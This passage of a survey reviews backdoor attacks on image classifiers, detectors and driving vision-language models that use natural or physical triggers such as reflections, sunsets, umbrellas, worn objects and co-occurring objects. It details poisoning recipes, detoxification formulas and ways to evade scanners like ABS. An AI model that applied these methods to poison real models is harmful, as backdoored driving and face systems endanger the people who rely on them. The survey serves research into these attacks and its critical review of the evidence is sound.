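Liu and colleagues tested Refool with reflections added by software, although Wenger and colleagues list it among backdoors that use light. They used the same kind of software on the training and test pictures, and took the test reflections from the set they had selected. The results show that a model can learn to respond to these overlays, but not whether a real window would have the same effect.

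Unlike the overlays, a real reflection varies in strength with the lighting on both sides of the glass, and its position shifts when the camera moves. The camera also adjusts exposure and contrast after light from the scene and the reflection has combined, whereas the formula adds pixel values in a finished picture. Most importantly, a real reflection shows whatever happens to be there rather than a picture favoured by the selection procedure. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) found that backdoors trained on a trigger with a fixed place and appearance become much less effective when either changes at test time. Refool may be less affected because its reflections vary more than the patches in the attacks that paper considered, but measuring how much this helps would require a test with real glass.

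The supplement includes three photographs with real reflections, which an ordinary classifier got wrong. It labelled one black bear a rocking chair with 82% confidence. These photographs are weak evidence for the attack because the classifier had no backdoor and they come from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. They show that glare can cause errors, but a backdoor has to make the classifier output one particular label.

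No later study appears to have photographed subjects through real windows to see whether the reflections activate a backdoor. The evidence is stronger for triggers that people wear, because *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) used everyday objects that were in front of the camera. The published success rates for reflection backdoors apply directly to an attacker who can edit the image file, but there are no comparable figures for one who hopes to use a shop window or a windscreen.

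### Reflections in driving models

In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later applied the same digital method to models that answer written questions about pictures. They aimed to slow such a model down rather than make it answer wrongly. They used DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with six camera views per example and questions and answers about the road. In 10% of the training examples, they laid a faint reflection of a person, bicycle, car, motorbike, bus or bird over the front view. They kept the original answer but put a long, irrelevant opening before it, either the promise of a funny story or a notice that the model needed updating.

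An attack counted as successful if the model produced the irrelevant opening. Results varied widely between the two models tested, Qwen2-VL (2 billion weights) and LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion):

| Model | Success, funny story | Success, update notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 0% to 22% | 12% to 46% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 13% to 28% | 22% to 43% |

The ranges cover the six reflected objects. These rates are far below Refool's, even though the attack changed the answers in the poisoned examples, possibly because it chooses reflection pictures at random, whereas Refool selects them by trial. Poisoning more of the training pictures raised the rate greatly. For LLaMA-Adapter with bicycle reflections, it rose from 3% with 5% of the pictures poisoned to 71% with 20%. The details of that trend need some caution, because the two openings have identical scores on all measures at every poison rate except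 10%, which is unlikely if the scores came from separate runs.

The practical harm is also uncertain. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured delay by answer length. With a motorbike reflection and the story opening, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 words to 229 (about 30%). A car that had to wait for a 177-word answer before braking would be too slow even without the attack. The attack would matter more in a system designed to give short answers, where the same opening would multiply the delay.

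The backdoor also responded to reflections that differed from those used in training. A model trained with reflections in the front view responded to 43% of them in that view and 37% in the rear view. Bicycle reflections worked fairly well on a model trained with motorbike reflections, and vice versa. Reflections of unrelated objects sometimes activated the backdoor too. The researchers infer that the model had partly learned to respond to unusual reflections in general. That would make a reflection in a real window more likely to work as a trigger, but it would also make harmless reflections more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. All the reflections in these tests were again digital overlays.

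### Rain, shadow and projected light

Much of the work on rain and shadow concerns adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool an unpoisoned model. *AdvRain* (2023) searches for the positions in an image where raindrops most reduce a classifier's accuracy. One set of randomly placed drops, used as a stand-in for natural rain, lowered accuracy by 3%, while drops in carefully chosen positions lowered it by 60%. The drop came from the arrangement, so an attacker cannot just rely on natural rain. Similarly, a shadow of the right shape on a traffic sign can mislead an unpoisoned classifier.

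In principle, an attacker could train a classifier to assign the target label to any image with rain, and so would not need to arrange the trigger carefully. But rain is common in road scenes, so such a backdoor would noticeably lower clean accuracy. A less common condition, such as dense fog, would lower it less, but the attacker would have to wait for it. Evidence that real rain, fog or shadow can activate a planted backdoor is much harder to find than evidence that digital imitations can.

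Several attacks instead use other triggers and try to keep them working as weather and lighting change. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a driving world model, a system that predicts how a road scene will develop on video. Its trigger is an oncoming delivery rider in yellow. The attack inserts the rider into sunny, overcast, rainy and night-time clips, and adjusts the highlights and shadows to match. The variety is meant to keep the backdoor from depending on one kind of light. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) tested its triggers on a small robot vehicle and counted a success when the vehicle left its lane. The attack still worked as the viewpoint and lighting changed.

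Light that the attacker supplies has had more physical testing than natural light:

- *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) uses a lamp that flickers too fast for people to see. Many digital cameras record a picture row by row, so the flicker leaves bright and dark stripes across the face. People stop noticing flicker at around 70 cycles per second, while cameras can pick it up at several thousand.
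- *LaserGuider* (2024) uses the spot from a laser pointer. The attacker draws artificial spots on the training pictures and later points a real laser at the object.
- Wu and colleagues paint a traffic sign with ink that is transparent until an ultraviolet lamp makes it glow green. They trained the model on digital patches coloured with pixel values from photographs of real glowing ink.

None of these effects is natural, but the last two show that a backdoor trained on digital imitations can respond to real light. Wu and colleagues' trigger worked in 90% to 100% of daylight trials at one and two metres, but they give no success rates for three and four metres. At night it still worked at four metres, in 50% to 100% of trials depending on the angle. They attribute the difference to the lamp, whose beam spreads out and becomes too weak to light the ink in bright surroundings. A reflection on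 glass also fades when the scene behind the glass is much brighter than the reflected object.

### Sunsets and other changes to the whole picture

Late sun changes the colour and contrast of everything in view. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) used a sunset as the trigger in an attack they call DFST. The attacker controls the training and releases the finished model to the public.

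The trigger comes from a CycleGAN, an image generator that learns to convert pictures from one style to another without matched pairs. It was trained on 250 sunset photographs and 10% of the ordinary pictures in each class. One half of the generator learns to add the sunset style and the other half learns to remove it. A picture that passes through both should come back unchanged, and this requirement preserves its content. Unlike a Refool reflection, the resulting change depends on what is in the picture.

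Training on sunset pictures with the target label planted a backdoor, but the model learned to respond to any purplish tint, because all the sunset pictures had one. A defender can find such a simple rule by searching for a colour filter that activates the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a process they call detoxification, which trains the model not to rely on this shortcut.

The process begins by comparing the network's internal activity on each ordinary picture and its sunset version. Let δ be the increase in one neuron's activation. The neuron counts as compromised if

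δ > λ × (highest activation in its layer) and δ > γ × (its activation on the ordinary picture)

where λ and γ are thresholds that the attacker sets. The attacker then trains a second, smaller network to alter ordinary pictures so that they excite the compromised neurons. It minimises

−w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Here f₁ is the compromised neuron's activation, f₂ measures the change in the other neurons of its layer, f₃ measures how similar the altered picture looks to the original, and f₄ is the model's loss for the target label. The weights w₁ to w₄ balance these terms. The altered pictures contain the shortcut, such as a purple tint, but not the full sunset style. The attacker adds them to the training data with their correct labels and retrains the model so that the tint alone no longer triggers the backdoor. The attacker repeats this process until the smaller network can find no more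 simple shortcuts. By the third round, the remaining features were more complex than colour filters.

Cheng and colleagues tested nine models on CIFAR-10, GTSRB, faces and ImageNet, using 200 test pictures for each application. After the initial poisoning, the attack success rate was between 85% and 99.9%. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, on one of the face models, and clean accuracy rose slightly on several others. On the six CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models, both measures stayed high through detoxification. The whole attack took about six to nine hours on one graphics card, most of it spent training the generator.

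They also tested the altered pictures on models without a backdoor, to check that the original subject was still recognisable. These models correctly classified 55% to 88% of the sunset pictures and 41% to 67% of the pictures with Refool-style reflections, with accuracy below 50% for reflections on traffic signs. Reflections therefore cause many errors even without a backdoor. Only errors that assign the target label can inflate an attack success rate, so the effect on Refool's figures is probably modest.

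As with Refool, it is doubtful whether DFST's trigger should be called natural. The attacker activates the backdoor by passing a picture through the generator, and Cheng and colleagues assume that the model behaves normally on all other pictures. They do not report a test on photographs taken at sunset. If such photographs worked as triggers, the attacker would not need the generator, but anyone else could also activate the backdoor by taking a photograph at sunset. Detoxification may make this less likely, because it removes the broad colour cues that a real sunset would share with a generated one.

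*Color Backdoor* (2023) deliberately uses a colour change as its trigger, which is the kind of simple rule that Cheng and colleagues worked to remove from their models. It shifts every pixel by the same amount in a colour space, a system for describing colours as numbers. It finds the shift with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate shifts towards the ones that work best, and rejects any that make the picture differ too much from the original on three measures of visual quality. A uniform shift survives common image processing better than a small pattern does because it does not depend on any one part of the picture.

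*Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (2023) describes a whole-image attack that works on unedited photographs. The trigger is the faint signature that a particular phone camera leaves in every picture it takes. The model assigns the target label to pictures from that camera and classifies pictures from other cameras correctly. In tests on 21,500 photographs from various phones, the attack succeeded about as often as standard attacks. Because the signature occurs naturally, without any editing, this is a stricter test of a natural optical trigger than Refool or DFST. The attacker must take the picture with the right phone, so the method suits someone who submits photographs to a system but is of little use against a car that relies on its own cameras.

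## Combinations of familiar objects as triggers

Two common things can form a rare pair. If person A and person B each appear in one of every 1,000 photographs, independently of each other, only one photograph in a million shows both. An attacker who uses the pair gets the rarity that made green cars useful as a trigger, without having to find an unusual attribute.

In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) built backdoors triggered by combinations of familiar objects. Their main example is a face recogniser that identifies people correctly when they appear alone but labels a picture of A and B together as person C. In the experiment, A was the actor Aaron Eckhart, B was the politician López Obrador and C was a third person in the dataset. The attacker trains the model for a customer and has the full training set.

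### Why a network can learn a pair

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Lin and colleagues observed that a picture with features of two classes, A and B, raises the logits of both, even though the classifier reports only one answer. The network therefore already computes most of what the backdoor needs, and training only has to raise the logit of the target class, C, when those of A and B are both high.

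The invented logits below show a simple way to do this. The backdoor sets C's logit to the sum of the other two, minus 3.

| Picture | Logit of A | Logit of B | C, no backdoor | C, backdoor | Answer with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | A |
| Only B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 7 | B |
| A and B | 7 | 6 | 1 | 10 | C |

Each class's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. For the picture of both people, the model without a backdoor gives A about 73% and B about 27%, while the backdoored model gives C about 94%. The backdoor also raises C's logit when only one of the two people is present, but not enough to change the answer.

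Installing a reliable backdoor in a real network requires changing more than its last layer. When Lin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network, the backdoor worked 22.5% of the time. Retraining the last three layers raised this to 62.8%, and the last five to 77.0%.

A common trigger makes the backdoor conflict with the ordinary task. Using a pair of objects as the trigger also avoids this conflict, because a picture of object A alone keeps the label "A".

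### Three kinds of training pictures

Few photographs show both A and B, so the attacker makes such images with a program that Lin and colleagues call a mixer. For faces, it cuts the face out of one picture and pastes it into an unimportant part of another, varying the size and position. CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign pictures are only 32 pixels wide and the object nearly fills them, so for these the mixer joins half of one picture to half of another.

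The training set then contains three kinds of pictures:

- Normal pictures are ordinary ones with correct labels.
- Poisonous pictures combine A with B and have the label C.
- Mixed pictures combine two pictures of the same class, such as two photographs of one person, and have that class's correct label.

| Task | Classes | Normal | Mixed | Poisonous | Poisonous share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
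| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 9.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 17,644 | 17,644 | 820 | 2.3% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 299,983 | 299,983 | 467 | 0.08% |

The share of poisonous pictures is very small for faces mainly because that task has so many classes. In each task, the number of poisonous pictures equals the size of an average class, so if C is of average size, about half of the pictures labelled C are poisonous. The mixer also makes new combinations in every round of training, so the network trains on far more than 467 different poisonous faces.

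### The seam between two pictures

The training data includes mixed pictures to keep the model from relying on the sharp line left by joining two pictures, not to teach it about A and B. If only the poisoned pictures had such a line, the model could reduce its error by learning to predict C from the line and ignoring what is on either side of it.

Lin and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where an aeroplane and a car together were meant to produce the answer "bird". They examined their models with ABS, a scanner that stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from any that look suspicious. The last two columns give the share of ordinary pictures that ABS's best reconstruction pushed into one class, first using a pattern added to the picture and then using a filter applied to all of it. A share near 1 indicates a backdoor.

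| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Attack success | ABS, pattern | ABS, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal only (no backdoor) | 82.7% | – | 0.24 | 0 |
| Normal, mixed and poisonous | 82.4% | 80.8% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Normal and poisonous | 81.2% | 98.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mixed and poisonous | 78.7% | 79.9% | 0 | 1.0 |

Without mixed pictures, the model mostly learned to detect the join between the two halves of an image. The pattern that ABS reconstructed was a straight vertical line where the mixer had joined them. The attack's success rate was highest in this setting, at 98.4%, but a real photograph of an aeroplane beside a car has no join, so that figure is a poor guide to whether such a photograph would activate the backdoor.

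Mixed pictures put the same line in every class, so the line doesn't help predict C. With these pictures included, the success rate fell to 80.8%, and ABS no longer found the backdoor. Normal pictures were also necessary. When Lin and colleagues left them out, clean accuracy fell by four points and ABS found the backdoor again, this time as a filter.

The same problem can affect any experiment that creates its trigger with software, because the software may leave traces that are easier to learn than the intended feature. A high success rate does not rule this out if the test pictures were made with the same software.

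### How often the attack worked

| Task | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Success, A and B | Success, A and B with a third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 82.7% | 82.4% | 80.8% | – |
| Traffic signs | 94.5% | 94.0% | 85.6% | – |
| Faces | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.3% | 81.7% |

In the last column, the picture shows a third person and the attacker adds A and B in the background. The success rate is lower because the third person's features compete with the trigger. Lin and colleagues did not try this with objects or signs because those pictures are too small. Triggers of three and four people worked almost as well as pairs, with success rates of 85.0% and 83.6%.

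The mixer made the test pictures in the table, so they have the same kind of join as the training pictures. As a check, Lin and colleagues combined faces by hand in Photoshop. The backdoor fired on eight of nine pictures of A and B, and on seven of nine that included a third person. Eight out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. These were also edited pictures, not photographs of two people standing together.

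The attack also worked on face verification, in which a system decides whether two pictures show the same person. Such a system converts each face into a list of numbers, here 1,024, and measures the distance between the lists. Lin and colleagues trained it to produce similar lists for pictures showing both A and B and pictures of C. The attack succeeded 80.1% of the time, and the system's ordinary accuracy on a separate collection of faces was 88.6%.

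The paper's summary gives an average success rate of 76.5% over seven tasks, which is hard to interpret because it mixes two measures. Four of the seven figures are success rates (the three in the table and 89.2% for a text classifier), and they average 85.5%. The other three are mean average precision (mAP) scores for object detectors. This score rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false finds, so an mAP of 0.72 does not mean that the attack worked on 72% of pictures.

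The loss of clean accuracy may not be small on every dataset. In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran the composite attack on handwritten digits, with half a 0 joined to half a 1 as the trigger for "2". The attack succeeded 95.4% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for their ordinary network, a drop that a customer would notice at once. They ran it only as a comparison for their own attack, so they may not have tuned it much.

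### A person under an umbrella

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Its training pictures usually show several objects at once, so an attacker may find enough examples of a combination without making any. Lin and colleagues searched COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, for people holding an umbrella overhead, and trained the detector to report a traffic light there. They used the boxes already in the dataset to define the trigger:

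- The centre of the umbrella is above the top of the person's box.
- The person's centre lies between the left and right edges of the umbrella.
- The two boxes overlap, with a shared area of more than 7% of the area they cover together.
- The person's box is between 0.6 and 2.4 times as large as the umbrella's, which suggests that they are at a similar distance from the camera.

The detector found the false traffic lights with an mAP of 0.769 when the poison was real photographs and 0.727 when it was pictures from the mixer. The real photographs have no joins, so the attack does not need mixed pictures. Both scores are above the detector's ordinary mAP of about 0.57, which is an average over 80 kinds of objects, some of them hard to find. The backdoor also worked on a few new photographs the researchers took.

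Other combinations worked less reliably. The backdoored classifiers labeled a person walking a dog as a stop sign with an mAP of 0.75, and a cake with a knife as a bowl with an mAP of 0.645. On ILSVRC, which is less carefully annotated, a keyboard with a mouse was labeled a toaster with an mAP of only 0.521.

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) tested the umbrella trigger much more thoroughly, using a version of the same detector (YOLOv3), a newer one (YOLOv8) and video from a phone. The attacker changes only labels. Some models then detect a person under an umbrella as a stop sign, and others don't detect the person at all. The trigger requires the top of the person's box to lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and both sides of the person's box to lie within the umbrella's width. In COCO, 1,779 of 118,287 training pictures (1.5%) met these conditions.

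In six videos with the umbrella held steadily overhead, average success rates ranged from 98.8% to 99.7%. The lighting in these videos varied from indoor light to strong sun, and the distance from 1 to 17 metres. In three videos with the umbrella moving around, the averages ranged from 95.4% to 98.0%. The nine videos contain about 17,000 frames, but the results are closer to nine tests than to thousands because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the last three videos featured only two people and two umbrellas.

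Zhao and colleagues also examined the predictions that one of the detectors makes on several grids of different fineness. In a picture of three people, the probability of a stop sign on the 40 by 40 grid rose only around the person under the umbrella. It did not rise on the 80 by 80 grid, probably because each cell there draws on too small an area to include both objects. This is good evidence that the detector responds to the combination.

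These results are better evidence for a working natural trigger than the face experiments, but the trigger is also much more common. A and B may never meet by chance, whereas people hold umbrellas overhead whenever it rains, so a car with this backdoor would repeatedly misread pedestrians on a wet day. The 1.5% of COCO pictures that fit the rule barely affect an average over 80 classes, and ordinary detection scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiments fell by at most 0.9 points.

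### When only part of the combination is present

*Composite Backdoor Attack* does not report accuracy separately for pictures of A alone or B alone. The 99.7% accuracy shown beside its examples of single faces is an average over all 1,283 people, and it would fall by only about 0.16 points if the model misidentified A and B every time. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because aeroplanes and cars make up a fifth of the test pictures, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. Unless other classes improved, accuracy on those two can have fallen by no more than about 1.5 points on average.

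A more likely accident is that A appears with a bystander. None of the three kinds of training pictures is designed to show A with an unrelated person under a correct label, so the training doesn't directly teach the model that the second person has to be B.

As a possible defence, Lin and colleagues mixed random pairs of CIFAR-10 pictures and counted how the model classified them. When one picture was from class A, the most common output was A, followed by C. This could mean that combining A with any class pushes the model towards C, but it is also compatible with a model that responds only to the intended pair, A and B, because the count includes pairs on which the backdoor is supposed to fire. If one partner in ten is from class B and the backdoor fires on 80% of those pairs, they alone add eight percentage points to C's share, which is probably enough to put it in second place.

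*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) considers a trigger made of a hat and a bow tie, and defines the attack so that the model correctly classifies a face with only one of them. This definition describes the attacker's aim, and a trained model may fall short of it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often the backdoor fired when a person and an umbrella were both in view but in the wrong arrangement. It fired on an average of 0.5% to 3.9% of these frames, depending on the detector and the type of attack, and the highest rate for a single video was 11.0%. The errors they examined in that video came from frames that almost satisfied the rule, with the umbrella nearly overhead. A network trained on examples learns the rule only approximately, so an attacker cannot specify exactly which scenes will activate the backdoor.

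### A trigger that needs a smile or rain

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of each half of a combination separately. Their backdoor activates only when a trigger appears with an ordinary attribute that is irrelevant to the task, such as a smile in face recognition or rain in a picture of a traffic sign. They call it a horizontal class backdoor because the attribute occurs across classes, but only in some pictures of each class.

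The attacker adds two kinds of pictures to the training set. "Dirty" pictures have both the trigger and the attribute, and carry the target label. "Cover" pictures have the trigger without the attribute, and keep their true label. Like the mixed pictures in the composite attack, cover pictures stop the model from relying on an easier cue, in this case the trigger alone.

In the main experiments, the trigger was a plain white square, so only the attribute was natural. The rain was also artificial, added by software. In the table, the attacker supplies poisoned data but does not control training. Dirty and cover pictures together make up 12% of the training set for traffic signs and 15% for the other tasks.

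| Attribute | Success, square and attribute | Attribute alone | Square alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black paper (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Rain (traffic signs) | 98.9% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Smile (faces) | 92.6% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Open mouth (faces) | 93.8% | 4.7% | 8.2% |
| Glasses (faces) | 98.4% | 7.5% | 5.6% |

The third column matters most to ordinary users because many people wear glasses, but nobody wears a white square by chance. The model identified 7.5% of the test pictures that had glasses but no square as the target person.

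With fewer cover pictures, the square is more likely to trigger the target label on its own. At a poison rate of 1% on traffic signs, the attack's success rate was 72.4%, and the square alone produced the target label 21.5% of the time. At 4%, the success rate reached 92%, and both kinds of false activation were below 5%.

An attacker who controls training can do better by minimising

(loss on untouched pictures) + 0.3 × (loss on cover pictures) + 0.2 × (loss on dirty pictures)

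Ma and colleagues first trained without the last term and then added it. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 97.9% to 99.5%, and neither half alone produced the target label more than 2.8% of the time. When they used all three terms from the start on traffic signs, the success rate was only 68.1%, because the terms pull the weights in different directions.

The model also has to be able to detect the attribute in the image. In a skin-diagnosis task, the attribute was a patient age under 55, which is hard to judge from a close-up of skin. The attack succeeded 75.9% of the time, and the square alone triggered it in 16.3% of cases. Also training the network to estimate age improved these figures to 90.8% and 7.6%.

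In one experiment with a natural trigger, Ma and colleagues tried to make an object detector overlook a person who wore a particular blue T-shirt in the rain. They added 552 dirty and 552 cover pictures to about 14,000 training pictures. In tests on 100 pictures of each kind, the detector missed 87% of the people wearing the shirt in rain, 5% of those wearing it in dry weather and 4% of those in rain without it. Some of the misses in the last two groups may be ordinary errors, since a detector without a backdoor also overlooks people.

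Whether this is a new type of backdoor depends partly on what counts as the trigger. Ma and colleagues treat the shirt as the trigger and describe a backdoor that works on only some pictures containing it. The shirt and the rain could also count as the trigger together, which would make them a combination like the umbrella and the person. The practical difference is that the attacker controls the shirt but has to wait for the rain.

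*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a car's colour. It describes a backdoor that makes a model label a car as road only if the car is red and also carries an artificial mark, such as a faint circle. Red cars are common, but they are not supposed to trigger the backdoor without the mark. In the green-car attack, the colour alone was enough.

### Context in segmentation

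*Poisoning the Pixels* concerns semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. An attacker can use a backdoor to make the model label a person or vehicle as road. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attempts with natural triggers did poorly because the false labels did not fit their surroundings. A segmentation model learns which classes usually occur together, such as roads and pavements, and a cyclist-shaped area of "road" breaks that pattern.

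Their attack on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has four steps:

1. Cut a motorbike out of a picture in the dataset, using its existing pixel labels as an outline.
2. Paste it into a picture that contains a rider, and add it to that picture's labels.
3. Change the labels of the rider's pixels to "road".
4. Find the five classes that most often appear with road, and assign each of them four random pixels within the rider's area.

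The trigger is a single object. "Contextual" in the method's full name refers to the last step, which relabels only 20 of a picture's 65,536 pixels. The attacker poisons 10% of the training set.

Across three datasets and six network designs, the attack changed between 94.5% and almost 100% of the targeted pixels to the target class. An earlier attack that also used natural objects but lacked the last step changed between 71.5% and 95.7%. Abbasi, Gong and colleagues report an average improvement of 15.55%, although their detailed results show about 14.3 percentage points.

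Changing 20 pixels has a surprisingly large effect. The researchers ran the attack with and without this last step, and the attack succeeded more often with it on every model they tried. Success changed little when they used one to three of the related classes, and rose with four or five. This shows that the altered pixels have an effect, but not that context is the reason. A comparison with 20 pixels from unrelated classes would help to test whether context matters.

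The choice of classes may also matter more than these results suggest. In a separate test, ConSeg succeeded more than 96% of the time on every pair of classes. But when Zhang and colleagues used artificial marks on another collection of street scenes, they made the network label cars as road 94.3% of the time, riders only 40.5%, and trains only 1.4%. They attribute the differences to how similarly the network represents the two classes internally. The rarity of trains in street scenes could be another reason.

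The pasted motorbike again raises the problem of the seam. In Cityscapes, "rider" means a person on a bicycle, motorbike or similar vehicle, so the unpoisoned pictures include correctly labelled riders on real motorbikes, which contradict the rule that a rider should be labelled as road when a motorbike is present. The model may have learned to recognise some trace of the pasting, such as the cut edge or an unusual size or position. The attack's success rate stayed at about 94% when the researchers used other motorbikes, including some from a different dataset, but they pasted those in as well. Adding correctly labelled pictures with pasted motorbikes to the training set would remove that shortcut, as mixed pictures did for Lin and colleagues.

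## Everyday objects already present in public datasets

A photograph of a real scene has no pasted edge for a model to learn, but researchers have to take or find it. Researchers took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers for *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. In *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (2022), the published version of *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead searched public datasets for suitable photographs.

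### Sunglasses and bandanas

The volunteers in the face study posed indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, two temporary tattoos, white tape and clip-on earrings. The researchers put false labels on some of the pictures that showed an object, then retrained the last layers of three face-recognition networks. The falsely labelled pictures made up 25% of the training set.

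| Object | Success, VGG16 | Success, DenseNet | Success, ResNet50 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% to 100% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% to 100% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% to 92% |

Earrings worked poorly as triggers because people wear them at the edge of the face, and the networks rely mostly on the middle. When the researchers used software to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate to 81%.

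A harder test mixed the ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only the volunteers' pictures, using a public figure as the target label. Sunglasses triggered the backdoor 100% of the time, the bandana 98%, and white tape only 68%.

A worn object can activate a backdoor without any editing of the image file. But the dataset took months to collect and covers only ten people and seven objects. Studying a different object, or a task other than face recognition, would require taking new photographs.

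### From a dataset to a graph

Large public collections already contain many pictures that show two objects at once. Wenger and colleagues give the example of a table with a pencil on it. Changing the label from "table" to "chair" turns the picture into a poisoned example with the pencil as its trigger. A useful trigger has to appear alongside many different classes, and in enough pictures of each. They search for such objects in five steps:

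1. Make every class in the collection a node. Draw an edge between two nodes if some pictures show both objects, and give the edge a weight equal to the number of those pictures.
2. Delete edges whose weight is below a threshold, which was 15 in the main experiments.
3. Rank the nodes by centrality, a measure of how well connected each one is, and take the highest as candidate triggers.
4. For each candidate, take the classes that share an edge with it. Among these, look for the largest group in which no two classes share an edge. Mathematicians call this a maximum independent set.
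5. Build a training set from the chosen classes. Pictures without the trigger keep their labels, and pictures with it get the target label.

Centrality has several definitions, and Wenger and colleagues tried four. Degree centrality counts a node's edges. Closeness centrality is higher for nodes that are a short distance from all the others, and eigenvector centrality is higher for nodes whose neighbours are themselves well connected. Betweenness centrality, which they used for their main results, counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others:

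c(i) = Σ σⱼₖ(i) / σⱼₖ

Here σⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths between nodes j and k, σⱼₖ(i) is the number of those paths that pass through i, and the sum runs over all pairs of other nodes.

An invented collection with five classes shows how the steps fit together. The table gives the number of pictures in which each pair appears.

| | Guitar | Motorcycle | Helmet | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
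| Jeans | 150 | 110 | 90 | 80 |
| Guitar | – | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Motorcycle | 0 | – | 200 | 0 |
| Helmet | 0 | 200 | – | 0 |

The threshold of 15 removes the edge between guitar and umbrella, which leaves five edges. Jeans has four edges, motorcycle and helmet have two each, and guitar and umbrella have one each.

Jeans has a betweenness of 5 because, for five of the six pairs formed by the other four classes, the only shortest path goes through jeans. The sixth pair, motorcycle and helmet, shares an edge. Every other class has a betweenness of 0, so jeans becomes the candidate trigger.

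All four remaining classes share an edge with jeans, but motorcycle and helmet also share one with each other. The largest independent set therefore contains guitar, umbrella and either motorcycle or helmet. Suppose the researcher keeps motorcycle and chooses "guitar" as the target label. The researcher then relabels the 110 pictures of motorcycles with jeans and the 80 of umbrellas with jeans as "guitar", and keeps the correct labels for motorcycles and umbrellas without jeans.

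If helmets had stayed in the dataset, many of the relabelled motorcycle pictures would probably have shown a helmet too. The model could then have learned to associate helmets with "guitar", which would weaken the link with jeans and cause mistakes on ordinary pictures of helmets. The fourth step is meant to prevent this.

Finding the largest independent set is NP-hard, so with hundreds of classes, Wenger and colleagues approximate it by repeatedly running a faster algorithm that adds classes to a set until no more can join. Such a set may be far from the largest. For instance, if one class shared an edge with all the others, the algorithm could choose that class first and then be unable to add any more.

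Clean accuracy fell steadily as the threshold rose, because the search then treated classes that appeared together quite often as if they never did.

### Jeans, fences and doormats

Wenger and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet and to Open Images, a collection of about 1.7 million pictures with labels for every object that annotators found. They required at least five classes per trigger, with 200 clean pictures and 50 trigger pictures in each. (The invented example, with three classes, would fail.) They also left out human-related triggers such as hands, which could too easily activate a backdoor by accident. Many candidates remained, including these:

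| Collection | Trigger | Some of the classes it can poison |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Jeans | Clog, moped, gas mask, Siberian husky, photocopier |
| ImageNet | Chain-link fence | Tiger, cougar, Arctic fox, pickup truck, baseball player |
| ImageNet | Doormat | Loafer, golden retriever, beagle, guinea pig |
| Open Images | Jeans | Guitar, motorcycle, umbrella, high heels, horse |
| Open Images | Wheel | Train, aeroplane, ambulance, wheelchair, skateboard |
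| Open Images | Chair | Book, tent, lamp, swimming pool, Christmas tree |

The triggers on the list fit naturally into their pictures, such as a tiger behind a fence or a beagle on a doormat. But a model may not learn the intended trigger. Pictures with jeans usually also show the person wearing them, whereas many guitar pictures without jeans show only the guitar. A model could therefore reduce its error by learning to detect people instead of jeans, and its success rate on pictures with jeans would look the same. Similarly, a tiger behind a fence is probably in a zoo, so the model could learn to detect zoos. Testing it on people in skirts, or on zoo animals with no fence in view, would help show which feature had become the trigger.

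Wheels are an even stranger trigger because every ambulance has them. In a picture of an "ambulance without a wheel", the wheels must be out of view or an annotator did not mark them. The backdoor may then depend on how much of the vehicle is visible.

Errors in the labels add to the uncertainty. Open Images has labels that people checked, but ImageNet normally gives each picture only one label, so Wenger and colleagues used an object-recognition model to label its pictures. They set the model's confidence threshold by checking 20 pictures by hand. At that threshold, the model gave those pictures 14 false labels and missed 16 objects. Some ImageNet pictures labelled as containing jeans may therefore not contain any.

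### How well the triggers worked

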